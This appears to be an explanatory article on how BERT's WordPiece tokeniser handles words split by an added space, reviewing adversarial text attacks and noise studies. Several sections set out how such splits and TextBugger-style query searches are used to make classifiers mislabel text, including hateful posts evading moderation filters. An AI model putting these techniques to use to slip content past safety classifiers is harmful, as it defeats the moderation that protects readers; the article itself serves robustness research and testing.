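# Random word splits: how one added space affects BERT-style language models

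## How BERT turns text into word pieces

A random word split is a space added at a random place inside a word, such as when "charming" becomes "cha rming". A person can often still read the result. BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, receives "cha" and "rming" as two words, and nothing in its input marks them as halves of the same word. This is because of the steps that prepare the text for the model, most of which are simple enough to do by hand.

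### The model and its uses

BERT is an encoder, a model that takes in a whole text and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each part of it. Other software uses those vectors to label the text, search it or pick a phrase out of it. BERT does not write replies as a chatbot does. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the model as a stack of layers of the Transformer, the network design that chatbots also use. The smaller of the paper's two versions has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), and the larger has 24 layers and 340 million.

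Pre-training, the first of two training stages, uses about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random, and the model has to predict each of them from the context on both sides. The program replaces 80% of the chosen pieces with a blank placeholder and 10% with random pieces, and leaves the rest unchanged. Devlin and colleagues used this mix because the placeholder never appears once the model is in use. The model also learns to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Apart from the placeholders, the random pieces are the only noise added on purpose. They fill 1.5% of all positions, and each replaces one intact piece with another, so this noise does not include words split by an added space.

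The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to one task with labelled examples. In sentiment classification, for instance, the model classifies sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The smaller BERT reached 93.5% accuracy on a standard set of these sentences. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pre-training. For any result in the paper, it takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rented AI hardware.

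Encoders get less attention than chatbots in 2026, but people still use them a good deal. *Bekko Embedding* (2026), which aims to make compact search encoders even smaller, attributes this to their low running costs and high quality for their size. It lists their main uses as search, classification and finding names in text.

Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, add that the chatbot industry also uses encoders to fetch the documents a chatbot draws on, filter its training text, and score its answers during training. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends an encoder for tasks with a bounded input and a label, a span or a search score as output. The Ettin project provides some controlled evidence for that advice. It trained encoders and text-generating models of matched shape on the same data, and according to *NeoMME* (2026), the encoders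 did better at classification and retrieval and worse at generation.

Developers still download the original BERT, too. Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, shows 41.8 million beside the smaller lower-case version on its *BERT community* page, apparently a count of downloads. Friedman cautions in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the site counts requests for files, including automated ones. The number is therefore good evidence that developers keep fetching the model, but weaker evidence of how many products depend on it.

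Newer encoders may split text differently from BERT, so "BERT-style" here means models that share BERT's method, WordPiece. These models include DistilBERT, MobileBERT, Funnel Transformers and MPNet, according to *WordPiece tokenization*, a chapter of an online course by Hugging Face.

### Cutting at spaces

A separate program, the tokeniser, turns text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. A piece may be a whole word, a fragment or a single character. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in two steps. Pre-tokenisation first cuts the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks, then WordPiece cuts each word into pieces. In the paper's example, "john johanson's" becomes [john, johan, ##son, ', s]. The apostrophe and the "s" after it each count as a separate word.

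This list does not include the space between "john" and "johanson's". No entry in the vocabulary contains a space, and WordPiece processes one word at a time, so no piece can span a space, even one that doesn't belong there. The tokeniser has no step that checks whether "cha" and its neighbour would make a better word together.

BERT's preparation of Chinese text also relies on added spaces to force word boundaries. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so the software adds one on each side of every Chinese character before it splits the text. Song and colleagues note that each character then becomes a word of its own.

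### Longest match first

Within a word, WordPiece proceeds as follows:

1. Find the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, and write it down.
2. Put the mark ## in front of the letters that remain, and find the longest entry that matches the beginning of this remainder. Repeat until no letters remain.
3. If at some point no entry matches, discard the pieces found so far and return a single placeholder, the unknown token, for the whole word.

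An entry that starts with ## is a continuation piece, which can only follow another piece within the same word. If the vocabulary lists both "son" and "##son", the tokeniser treats them as separate entries, just as it does "son" and "tree".

BERT's word pieces don't always match the meaningful parts of a word. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. BERT splits "robustness" into [robust, ##ness], which separates the stem from the suffix, but it splits "adversarial" into [ad, ##vers, ##aria, ##l]. The tokeniser looks for the full word in its vocabulary, doesn't find it, and drops letters from the end until it reaches an entry, "ad". It then does the same with the remainder, "##versarial", to get "##vers", and continues until only "##l" is left. *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System* (Song and Zhou, 2021) says that such pieces often retain linguistic meaning, which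 lets a model infer something about a word that has no entry of its own. This is true of "robustness", but it is harder to see what "##aria" contributes to "adversarial", except that the model may have met the same sequence of pieces in training and learned what it stands for.

The Hugging Face course illustrates the rules with a toy vocabulary of ten entries: b, h, p, ##g, ##n, ##s, ##u, ##gs, hu and hug. "Hugs" becomes [hug, ##s]. The pieces "hu" and "##gs" would also spell it, but the algorithm takes the longest match at the start, "hug", and never revises a match. "Bugs" becomes [b, ##u, ##gs]. "Bum" starts with "b" and "##u", but the vocabulary has no "##m", so the whole word becomes the unknown token.

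Adding a space to "hugs" gives "hu gs". The first half matches the entry "hu", but the second half has no match because the only entry that spells "gs" is a continuation piece, which can't start a word. The output is therefore "hu" and an unknown token, even though the letters of "hugs" and their order haven't changed.

The real vocabulary can represent far more strings. Its construction starts with every character that begins a word in the training text and every character that occurs inside one. In a large English corpus, that should cover all the ordinary letters in both positions, so BERT can nearly always spell out an English string, letter by letter if necessary, and uses the unknown token mostly for rare symbols.

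Which longer fragments earn an entry depends on how often they occur. Google never released the program that chose them, and the course offers what it calls a best guess. Starting from single characters, the program repeatedly merges the adjacent pair with the highest score:

score = frequency of the pair ÷ (frequency of the first part × frequency of the second part)

The toy corpus contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The pair "##u" and "##g" is the most frequent, occurring 20 times, but "##u" occurs in every word, which lowers the pair's score to 1/36. The pair "##g" and "##s" occurs only 5 times but is chosen because its score is higher, at 1/20. The rule therefore favours parts that rarely occur apart. It counts pairs only within words, which are separated by the spaces in the training text, so the vocabulary reflects normally spaced writing.

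### From pieces to a prediction

The tokeniser gives BERT a list of numbers, one per piece, instead of letters. Each number selects a row from a table of learned vectors, called embeddings. In the smaller BERT, each row holds 768 numbers. "son" and "##son" have separate rows despite their shared spelling, so any similarity between the rows has to come from training. The model adds two more vectors to each row, one for the piece's position in the text and one for whether it belongs to the first or second input passage. If a word takes up an extra piece, every later piece therefore moves along by one position.

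The layers then mix these vectors through attention. For each piece, a layer scores every piece in the text for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum transformed copies of the vectors. The smaller BERT does this 12 times in parallel in each layer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) stresses that a piece in BERT draws on the text on both sides of it, while a piece in a chat model can draw only on the text before it. After the last layer, the vector for "##ness" in "robustness" can carry information from "robust" and the rest of the sentence. This vector is the model's representation of the piece in its context.

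Attention can link word pieces across a space as readily as within a word, so a model could in principle learn to treat "cha" followed by the pieces of "rming" much as it treats "charming". Only experiments can determine how far this happens.

To get a label out, Devlin and colleagues place a special marker in front of every input. It stands for no word, and its final vector, C, serves as a summary of the whole text once fine-tuning has taught the model to use it that way. A single added layer with a table of weights W converts C into a probability for each label:

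p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

Softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With two labels, favourable and unfavourable, W holds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. These are the only new parameters, though fine-tuning also adjusts all the old ones. Some classifiers average the vectors of all the pieces instead of using C. In both designs, a changed piece anywhere in the text can change the result, because its vector feeds into the others at every layer.

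Other kinds of tokeniser treat the space differently. A word-level tokeniser splits text at spaces and marks any word missing from its vocabulary as unknown, so "cha rming" would probably become two unknowns. Byte-pair encoding, the method GPT-3 uses, also builds fragments, but it merges the most frequent pair at each step and splits new text by applying those merges in the same order. In the toy example, it splits "hugs" into [hu, ##gs], and an unseen character makes only that character unknown, not the whole word. Many versions keep the space. The GPT-2 tokeniser, for example, attaches it to the front of the next word, so an added space still forces a boundary but also becomes part of the next piece. A character-level model reads every character separately, including the space, so "cha rming" differs from "charming" only by that one symbol.

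## What a random word split is, and why it is called an attack

### The operation

To split a word at random, a program takes a word of n letters, draws one of the n − 1 places between two neighbouring letters, and puts a space there. "Charming" has eight letters, so there are seven possible results:

c harming, ch arming, cha rming, char ming, charm ing, charmi ng, charmin g

Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another, and it is 1 for each of the seven splits. The letters and their order don't change, so a reader can recover the original by ignoring the new space. The splits are not equally harmless, because "charm ing" keeps the stem whole, while "c harming" contains an unrelated and unpleasant word. Any single number for the effect of a word split is therefore an average over split positions whose effects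 may differ greatly.

In a longer text the choices multiply. Take eight words of six letters each:

- Splitting exactly one of them gives 8 × 5 = 40 variants.
- Splitting exactly two gives 28 × 5² = 700.
- Splitting all eight once gives 5⁸ = 390,625.

If a word may also be split in several places, or not at all, each of the five gaps between its letters either has a space or doesn't. Each word then has 2⁵ = 32 possible forms, and the whole text has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

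In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) call this a "combinatory explosion" and expect it to limit any defence that trains a model on split examples. But only the number of whole texts explodes. The number of distinct split words grows in proportion to the vocabulary, and the eight words above produce 40 in total. A model that learned to handle each split word separately would not need to see all 390,625 combinations.

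### From spam to software libraries

Spammers were already breaking up words with spaces in the mid-2000s to get past email filters. Gröndahl and colleagues applied the trick to hate speech. They rebuilt seven classifiers from earlier work and assumed an adversary who controls every character of a hateful post but cannot see inside the model. The adversary wants the classifier to label the post as ordinary speech while readers still understand the message. Whitespace insertion, one of six automatic changes they tried, added a space before a randomly selected character in each content word (roughly, a word that carries meaning, unlike "the" or "of").

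Their reasoning concerned models with a whole-word vocabulary, where a split turns one known word into two unknown ones. They expected models that read single characters to be much less susceptible. None of the seven classifiers was BERT, which seldom needs the unknown token. The reasoning applies to BERT only in a weaker form, because a split produces unfamiliar pieces instead of unknown words.

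In the same year, *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) included the operation, under the name "Insert", in a general attack on text classifiers. Insert is one of five small changes the attack can make to a word. The others delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a character with a look-alike or a nearby key, or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning. A footnote restricts Insert to words shorter than six characters, because a longer word might break into two legitimate words. Yet the three examples in the paper's table, "f oolish", "awfull y" and "clich es", all come from seven-letter words. One of the sample attacks contains "awf ul", which is within the limit, so it is hard to tell how strictly the program applied the rule.

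Programmers have since built the operation into libraries for data augmentation, the practice of making extra training or test examples by altering existing ones. One such library is nlpaug, published by Ma as *NLP Augmentation* (2019). A code comment in its word-splitting class, SplitAug, cites the TextBugger paper as the source, but SplitAug excludes short words instead of long ones. By default, it skips words of fewer than four letters and sets no upper limit, so only words of four or five letters can be split under both rules.

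nlpaug's other defaults are to split 30% of the words, rounded up, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10. It therefore splits 6 words in a 20-word sentence. The maximum takes effect at 34 words, where 30% rounds up to 11. In a 100-word text, nlpaug splits only 10% of the words.

If SplitAug chooses words the way nlpaug's synonym class does, it splits more than 30% of the longer words. The synonym class sets the number of words to change as a share of all the words, then picks them from the words it is allowed to change. If ten of the 20 words have four letters or more, SplitAug would split six of those ten. Short words are mostly grammatical words such as "the" and "of", so the splits fall largely on the words that a sentiment classifier relies on.

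The code that chooses where to split a word departs slightly from the definition. It draws a number from 1 to n − 2, so it never puts the space before the last letter. For example, "charming" cannot become "charmin g", and a four-letter word has two possible splits instead of three.

Forte (2020), a language-processing toolkit, can split any word longer than one letter at any of the n − 1 places. By default it splits 10% of the words, rounded up, which is two in the 20-word sentence. The example in its documentation turns "I will be there soon." into "I w ill be there so on.", where "ill", "so" and "on" are all legitimate words. Li and colleagues' limit of under six letters, which was meant to prevent this, would have allowed both splits, so it reduces the problem without removing it.

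Experiments on "random word splits" can differ several-fold in the number of words they split. In a 20-word sentence with ten content words, Gröndahl and colleagues' method splits ten words, nlpaug splits six and Forte splits two.

### Changes that resemble a word split

A letter typo changes the letters but not the spaces. TextAttack, a library for testing language models with attacks, has a recipe that imitates common typing errors by swapping neighbouring letters, deleting or inserting a letter, or replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key. BERT still treats "chrming" as one word but "cha rming" as two. The edit distances can also differ, because swapping two letters counts as two replacements, while a word split is always one insertion.

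The reverse operation, merging words, turns "so charming" into "socharming", also at an edit distance of 1. Gröndahl and colleagues tested it separately by removing every space in a post, which they concede makes the post much harder to read. An extra space between two words has no effect on BERT, because pre-tokenisation discards all spaces.

Some collections mix these changes. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) describes 117 transformations, including a "Whitespace Perturbation" that adds or removes spaces at random. A result for it is weak evidence about added spaces alone. Another transformation can put a space between all the characters, as in "c h a r m i n g", which splits one word seven times and leaves BERT with only single letters.

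Non-canonical tokenisation changes no characters. In the previous section's toy example, the tokeniser cuts "hugs" into [hug, ##s], but someone with control over the model's input could feed it [hu, ##gs] instead. A person who can only submit text, such as the author of a post, cannot do this. The piece "##gs" also keeps the mark that ties it to the piece before, which a fragment after an added space lacks. Experiments on non-canonical tokenisation can suggest how a model handles odd pieces, but they do not test the false word boundary that an added space creates.

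### Random splits and chosen splits

A split is random when the program picks the word and the place to split it by chance, without testing the effect on the model. It is chosen when an attacker tries several splits on the model and keeps the one that harms its performance most. Gröndahl and colleagues insert whitespace as an attack, but they do so at random. Dhole and colleagues cite a proposal by Tan and others to measure a model's average performance with random changes and its worst-case performance with optimised ones. Dhole and colleagues' own tool, NL-Augmenter, measures only average performance.

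A random split can succeed far less often than one chosen by testing. Suppose that just one of the 40 single-split variants above makes a classifier err. A random split then succeeds 2.5% of the time, while an attacker who can test all 40 always succeeds. But an attacker who draws a new random split 100 times, and can see whether each version got through, has a 92% chance of finding that variant. The number of tries a system allows, and what it reveals after each one, may therefore matter as much as how the attacker chooses where to split.

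TextBugger needs far fewer queries than a full search. When the attacker can only query the model, TextBugger first ranks the sentences, then removes each word in turn and records how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Starting with the word that matters most, it tries the available changes and keeps the one that lowers this confidence most. It then moves to the next word, and stops when the label changes or the text differs too much from the original. For a single 20-word sentence, the ranking takes about 20 queries and each altered word takes about five more. When the attacker has full access to the model, Li and colleagues rank the words by gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's vector.

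Even in this attack, the position of the space may be random. TextAttack's version of TextBugger skips very common words such as "the", drops the length limit and uses the same greedy search. The component that adds the space, *Word Swap by Random Character Insertion*, proposes only one random position per word each time it runs. Like nlpaug, it never puts the space before the last letter, so it could not produce Li and colleagues' own example, "awfull y". The search chooses the word and the kind of change, but not where the split falls. Because it chooses among five kinds of change for each word, TextBugger's success rate doesn't show how much the splits contributed.

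### The argument in four premises

Li and colleagues define the goal formally. A classifier F gives a text x its correct label y, and the attacker looks for a text x′ that satisfies two conditions:

F(x′) ≠ y and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

S measures similarity, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. According to the notes in TextAttack's code, Li and colleagues convert both texts into vectors with a separate language model, compare their directions, and require a score of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. This check is easy to automate, but it uses a model's score in place of a reader's judgement. If the similarity model handles added spaces poorly, it would reject texts that people read easily.

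Applied to BERT, the case for calling a random word split an attack has four premises:

1. The added space replaces familiar pieces with unfamiliar ones.
2. The model computes a worse representation from the new pieces.
3. People still understand the text.
4. The model's prediction changes from right to wrong.

To count as an attack, a word split only has to leave the text readable and cause the model to make a wrong prediction. The claims about pieces and representations explain why this should work, but the attack could succeed for some other reason even if those claims were false. That would matter mostly to someone building a defence, because they would be fixing the wrong problem.

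It is easiest to check whether the pieces become unfamiliar, because this takes only the tokeniser and counts of how often each piece occurs in ordinary text. The premise fails if most splits yield pieces about as common as the ones they replace. Some splits will be mild, such as a space after "robust" in "robustness". BERT already cuts the word there, so the space leaves the first piece unchanged.

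Any change to the input changes the vectors somewhat, so the claim that splitting a word makes its representation worse needs a definition of "worse". A sensible one is that the vectors have lost information the task requires. To test this, one could train a simple classifier to predict a word's sentiment from the vectors of intact words, then apply it to those of split words. If it did as well on "cha rming" as on "charming", attention would have recombined the halves, and the claim would be false for that word.

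Whether people still understand split text has to be tested with readers. Gröndahl and colleagues assert that inserted spaces affect readability only slightly, which is plausible for one split but less obvious when every content word is split. The premise would be refuted if readers often failed to recover the original word or labeled the split text differently from the intact text. Slower reading would not be enough to refute it, because Gröndahl and colleagues, in discussing merged words, take the adversary's main aim to be getting the message across, even if reading it takes some effort. An attacker who also had to escape the notice of human moderators would face a stricter standard, because an added space is plainly visible.

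Comparing the model's answers on the same texts with and without the splits shows whether the splits affect its predictions. If accuracy stays the same, random splits are not an effective attack, even if they change the pieces. If accuracy falls, a useful control is to delete the same words outright. If the model does no worse with "cha rming" than with the word missing, it has only lost the information the word provided, but if it does worse, the fragments are causing additional errors.

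For a split to count as an attack, people must also be able to understand the same text that the model mislabels. Suppose people understand 90% of a set of split reviews and the model newly mislabels 10%. The mislabelled reviews could be the same 10% that people can't understand, so these figures alone don't show an attack. Splitting "notable" into "not able", for example, might well mislead both readers and the model.

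## How one added space changes the pieces

The argument that a random word split is an attack starts from the claim that the added space replaces familiar pieces with unfamiliar ones. BERT's tokeniser never produces a piece that spans a space, so splitting a word that it would otherwise read as a single piece always removes that piece. The new pieces may or may not be unfamiliar, depending on where the space falls and what else the vocabulary lists.

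### The seven splits of "charming"

A small vocabulary, invented for this example, is enough to work through every case. It has thirteen entries that can start a word (charming, charm, char, cha, ch, c, harming, arming, ming, ing, r, n, g) and four continuation pieces (##ming, ##in, ##i, ##g). The intact word matches "charming" and becomes one piece. When a space splits the word, the tokeniser looks for the longest match first in each half separately:

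| Split | Pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| c harming | c, harming | 2 |
| ch arming | ch, arming | 2 |
| cha rming | cha, r, ##ming | 3 |
| char ming | char, ming | 2 |
| charm ing | charm, ing | 2 |
| charmi ng | charm, ##i, n, ##g | 4 |
| charmin g | charm, ##in, g | 3 |

In "cha rming", "cha" is in the vocabulary but "rming" is not. The tokeniser tries "rming", "rmin", "rmi" and "rm" before it finds a match in "r", and then it matches the rest with "##ming". "Charmi ng" needs the most pieces because neither half is in the vocabulary.

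The seven splits produce 18 pieces in total, an average of 18/7, or about 2.6, compared with one for the intact word. nlpaug and TextAttack never put the space before the last letter, so their average would be 15/6 = 2.5. These numbers depend on the vocabulary. If it also contained "rming", for instance, "cha rming" would need only two pieces. But with any vocabulary, all seven splits remove the piece "charming" and produce at least two pieces, because each half needs at least one.

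### Three effects of the space

The tokeniser can't match an entry across the added space, even if a longer entry would have matched in the intact word, so it starts a new search at the first letter of the second half. This is why "harming" appears in the table, although the tokeniser doesn't use it to split the intact word.

The second half also loses its continuation mark. In "charming", the letters "ming" are inside a word, so only a marked entry such as "##ming" can match them. In "char ming", they begin a word, so the tokeniser looks up "ming", which has a separate vector from "##ming".

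The space has no piece of its own, so the missing mark is the only trace of it that reaches the model. This can cause problems in other work too. *BERT Meets Chinese Word Segmentation* (2019) describes a system that labels where words begin and end, and that replaces the space between two consecutive English words with a spare vocabulary entry.

BERT's mark also shows only whether a piece continues a word, not whether more of the word follows. According to *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026), Schuster and Nakajima's 2012 version of WordPiece recorded whether there was a space on each side of a piece, so the same whole word could take different forms depending on the spaces around it. Under that scheme, "charm" before a space and "charm" inside "charming" would be different entries, and adding a space after "charm" in "charming" would change the marking of both halves.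 BERT uses one entry for both, so the added space changes the marking of only the second half.

Finally, the extra pieces move the rest of the text to later positions. In the "charming" example, a split moves everything after the word by an average of 11/7, or about 1.6, places. If each of nlpaug's six splits in a 20-word sentence had the same average effect, the last piece would move by about nine places. This is probably the mildest of the effects, since adding "very" before "charming" also moves the rest of the sentence, and BERT's training text contains many sentences with an extra adverb.

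An ordinary word-splitting experiment mixes all these effects, so it can't show which of them causes the damage, but some inputs isolate a single effect. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) prints BERT's pieces for several words, including "communicates", which becomes [communicate, ##s]. Adding a space before the final letter should give [communicate, s]. The number of pieces, their positions and the first piece all stay the same, so any difference in the model's answer comes from losing the ## mark. An experimenter could test the shift in position by adding a harmless word earlier in the sentence, and could test the loss of the whole-word piece by feeding the model a non-canonical tokenisation such as [char, ##ming], which breaks up the word but keeps the mark.

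### Stems, other words and fragments

"Charm ing" divides the word between its stem and its ending. The first piece is a common word with nearly the right meaning, and only the ending is out of place. Kumar and colleagues give two real words that BERT already splits this way, "stardom" as [star, ##dom] and "emailed" as [email, ##ed]. Adding a space at the same point leaves "star" and "email" unchanged but turns the endings into separate words, for which BERT may have learned different meanings. In a lower-case vocabulary, for example, the name Ed also appears as "ed".

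A random split seldom falls between a word's stem and its ending. "Charming" has one such boundary among its seven possible split positions, "robustness" has one among nine, and many words have none.

Splitting "charming" into "c harming" or "ch arming" creates a different English word, "harming" or "arming". These splits need few pieces, and the pieces may be familiar. "Harming" is an ordinary word that could have appeared in a model's training data about as often as "charming". The claim about unfamiliar pieces would then be false in such cases, taken literally, but the split may still do harm because the model receives a familiar piece with the wrong meaning.

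Short words can break in this way too. In one of Kumar and colleagues' sentences, a typo turns "rather" into "rathee", which BERT splits into [rat, ##hee]. An added space can also produce "rat" without changing a letter, since BERT should split "rat her" into the common words "rat" and "her".

*TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects language models, gives a Turkish example. When "gün sayısı" ("day count") contains a spacing error, multilingual BERT's tokeniser produces [gün, ##s, ay, ##ısı]. The ## marks show that the space has moved one letter to the right, giving "güns ayısı". This is not quite a word split, because it takes two edits, one space removed and one added. As expected, though, the added space makes the second word begin with a new piece, "ay", which is Turkish for "moon". The piece "gün" is unchanged. *TokSuite* contrasts this with ByT5, a model that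 reads text byte by byte, where such an error changes the sequence predictably and leaves only known bytes.

Most of the remaining splits produce fragments. For example, "charmi ng" becomes [charm, ##i, n, ##g]. These pieces are not necessarily rare, since a single-letter piece can occur in many words, and "##g" may have appeared in BERT's training data more often than "charming". But this particular sequence of pieces, in which "n" begins a word, probably did not appear there.

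Vocabulary counts by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, show why the tokeniser falls back on short pieces. They compared the number of continuation pieces of each length with the number of possible letter strings:

| Letters in the piece | Entries in the vocabulary | Possible strings | Share |
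|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| 2 | 438 | 676 | 65% |
| 3 | 1,438 | 17,576 | 8% |
| 4 | 1,573 | 456,976 | 0.3% |

A random string of letters will therefore seldom match anything longer than two letters. The halves of an English word are not random, so they should produce longer matches more often than these percentages indicate.

The second half has another advantage because its first piece comes from the unmarked entries. Liu and colleagues count 4,170 continuation pieces of up to five letters, in a vocabulary that normally has about 30,000 entries. Even counting longer continuation pieces, the unmarked entries are probably the large majority, and many are whole words. Losing the mark can therefore lead to a longer match or a shorter one.

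If a word has its own piece, splitting the word always removes that piece. The split may replace it with a related word, an unrelated word or a string of common fragments, so calling the new pieces "unfamiliar" is too simple. A proper test would split a large sample of words at every position, then count how often the new pieces, and the new sequences of pieces, occur in ordinary text.

### Words that BERT already cuts

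The change is smaller when BERT has no single piece for the intact word. If the invented vocabulary did not list "charming", the tokeniser would cut the intact word into three pieces, [charm, ##in, ##g]. The seven splits would produce the same pieces as before, with an average of 2.6 per split, so adding a space would on average make the list slightly shorter.

Three of the seven splits would also keep some of the old pieces. The split "charmin g" keeps "charm" and "##in", "charmi ng" keeps "charm" and "##g", and "charm ing" keeps "charm". The other four splits keep none.

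Every piece that ends at or before the added space stays the same, whatever the vocabulary. The tokeniser starts the piece at the same letter as before, and the vocabulary entry it chose still fits. A longer entry cannot replace it, because any entry that matches the shortened word would also have matched the full word, and the tokeniser would already have chosen it.

After the added space, the original pieces return only if a new piece ends where an original one ended. From that point, the tokeniser has the same letters left to match, with the same "##" prefix, so it produces the same pieces. In "charmi ng", the new piece "n" ends where the original "##in" did, so "##g" follows as before.

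*BERT Meets Chinese Word Segmentation* shows BERT's tokeniser cutting "Confluence" into [con, ##fl, ##ue, ##nce], probably with the vocabulary of the Chinese model, which would have less room for English words. A space can go in nine places in this ten-letter word. Seven of them leave "con" intact, five also leave "##fl", and three leave "##ue" as well. A space near the end therefore changes little, while a space after the first or second letter changes at least the beginning and possibly every piece.

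Common words are more likely than rare ones to have their own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. An added space can therefore replace a single piece that the model saw often in training with pieces it saw less often, whereas a rare word is often already in fragments. If a sentiment classifier relies mainly on common words of praise and blame, random splits affect words that the tokenizer would otherwise probably keep whole.

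### Measurements with letter typos

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta gave an early account of how noise affects BERT's pieces. They were building a system that screened job applicants over WhatsApp, and the applicants' messages contained many typing errors. To imitate these errors, they replaced a fixed percentage of the characters in both the training and test texts with neighbours on the keyboard, but they added no spaces.

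In a sample sentence of twelve words with 5% noise, four words contain an error, and the number of pieces rises from 13 to 17. "Nature", typed as "natuee", becomes [nat, ##ue, ##e], and "its", typed as "8ts", becomes [8, ##ts]. "And", typed as "abd", still takes one piece because "abd" is in the vocabulary. That error doesn't change the number of pieces, but the model still loses the word "and".

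Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller, lower-case version of BERT on three tasks. On short extracts from film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.89 without noise to 0.80 with 5% noise and 0.70 with 10%. On full-length film reviews, it fell from 0.93 to 0.79 and then 0.62. The percentages refer to characters, so 5% noise alters nearly a quarter of five-letter words.

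They attribute the losses to WordPiece, on the grounds that nobody could reconstruct the meaning of "nature" from "nat", "##ue" and "##e". To look for a simple remedy, they replaced BERT's tokeniser during fine-tuning and testing. One alternative cut text only at spaces, so every misspelled word without an entry became an unknown token. The other cut words into strings of up to six characters, most of which were also missing from BERT's vocabulary. The task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and the scores are correlations with human ratings:

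| Tokeniser | Clean text | 5% of characters replaced | 10% replaced | 15% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Spaces only | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Strings of up to six characters | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The table stops at 15% because the paper prints two different WordPiece scores for 20% noise, 0.29 and 0.39.

WordPiece scores highest at every noise level, which suggests that odd fragments are still more useful to BERT than unknown tokens. But the comparison favours WordPiece because BERT learned its vectors with it, and the other two tokenisers already score much lower on clean text. Relative to its own clean score, WordPiece doesn't consistently decline less than cutting at spaces only. It keeps 84% of that score with 5% noise, 73% with 10% and 45% with 15%, while cutting at spaces only keeps 86%, 59% and 48% of its own. The experiment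 therefore doesn't establish Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that WordPiece causes the decline. A model trained from the start with another tokeniser would be a fairer comparison.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the change in the pieces directly. They tokenised texts before and after adding noise, computed the edit distance between the two lists, counting edits to whole pieces rather than characters, and divided it by the length of the clean list. They replaced 10% of the characters with random ones in one condition and deleted 10% of the words in another.

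| Tokeniser | 10% of words deleted | 10% of characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| SentencePiece | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 |

With WordPiece, character noise changes the list of pieces about eight times as much as word noise at the same rate, mostly because it makes more edits. A text of 20 five-letter words has 100 letters, so a 10% rate means about ten replaced letters but only two deleted words. Tao and colleagues report that each replaced character changes between 2.7 and 3.7 pieces, and each deleted word between 1.0 and 1.7. Replacing one letter therefore changes the list perhaps two or three times as much as deleting a whole word.

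The study also covers keyboard typos, text-scanning errors, swapped neighbouring letters and deleted characters, but not added spaces, so it offers only an indirect estimate for word splits. By the same measure, splitting "charming" changes 2.6 pieces on average, counting the old piece removed and all the new ones added. This is close to the range for a replaced letter, but only by coincidence, because the vocabulary is invented.

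An added space could change a word's pieces more or less than a replaced letter does. A replaced letter creates sequences that are rare in English, such as the "sf" in "bosfon". Liu and colleagues report that BERT cuts "bosfon" into [bo, ##sf, ##on], although "boston" is a single piece. A space keeps all the letters in order, so each half can still match a long vocabulary entry. However, a space also removes a continuation mark (##), while a typo leaves the marks on the rest of the word. Running BERT's tokeniser on a few thousand sentences could settle the question without running the model.

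The effect also depends on how the edits are distributed. Tao and colleagues kept the share of corrupted characters fixed but grouped them into runs. The distance was 0.73 with single characters and 0.36 with runs of twelve, because the runs damaged fewer words. Programs that split words at random usually put one space in each chosen word, which spreads a given number of edits over as many words as possible.

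To test whether the change in pieces affects the model's output, Tao and colleagues trained CANINE, a model that reads single characters, with the same recipe as three models that read word pieces, one of them BERT. The models again rated how similar sentences were. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the others kept 53% on average. With 10% of the words deleted, all four kept between 85% and 90%. Reading characters therefore avoided about a third of the loss from replaced characters.

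CANINE differs from BERT in more than its input, so it is uncertain how much of the difference in their results comes from the pieces. CANINE's remaining loss presumably comes from the missing letters. A word split removes no letters, so a character-based model might handle it even better, but this experiment didn't test that.

The number of changed pieces does not measure the harm by itself. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the list of pieces by the same amount, a word edit moved the model's representation about three times as far as a character edit. A split that changes three pieces may therefore do less damage than deleting one important word.

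### What "out of vocabulary" means

The phrase "out of vocabulary", often used for altered words in discussions of noisy text, has several meanings. In a model with a whole-word vocabulary, it means that the word has no entry and the model receives the unknown token instead, without any of the word's letters.

Some writers call a word "out-of-vocabulary" for BERT only if the tokeniser replaces it with the unknown token because it can't spell the word out even letter by letter. Others use the term for any word without its own vocabulary entry, such as "communicates", which still reaches the model with all its letters but in two pieces. Kumar and colleagues use it for words that appear in live use but not in the training data, a definition based on the data rather than the vocabulary.

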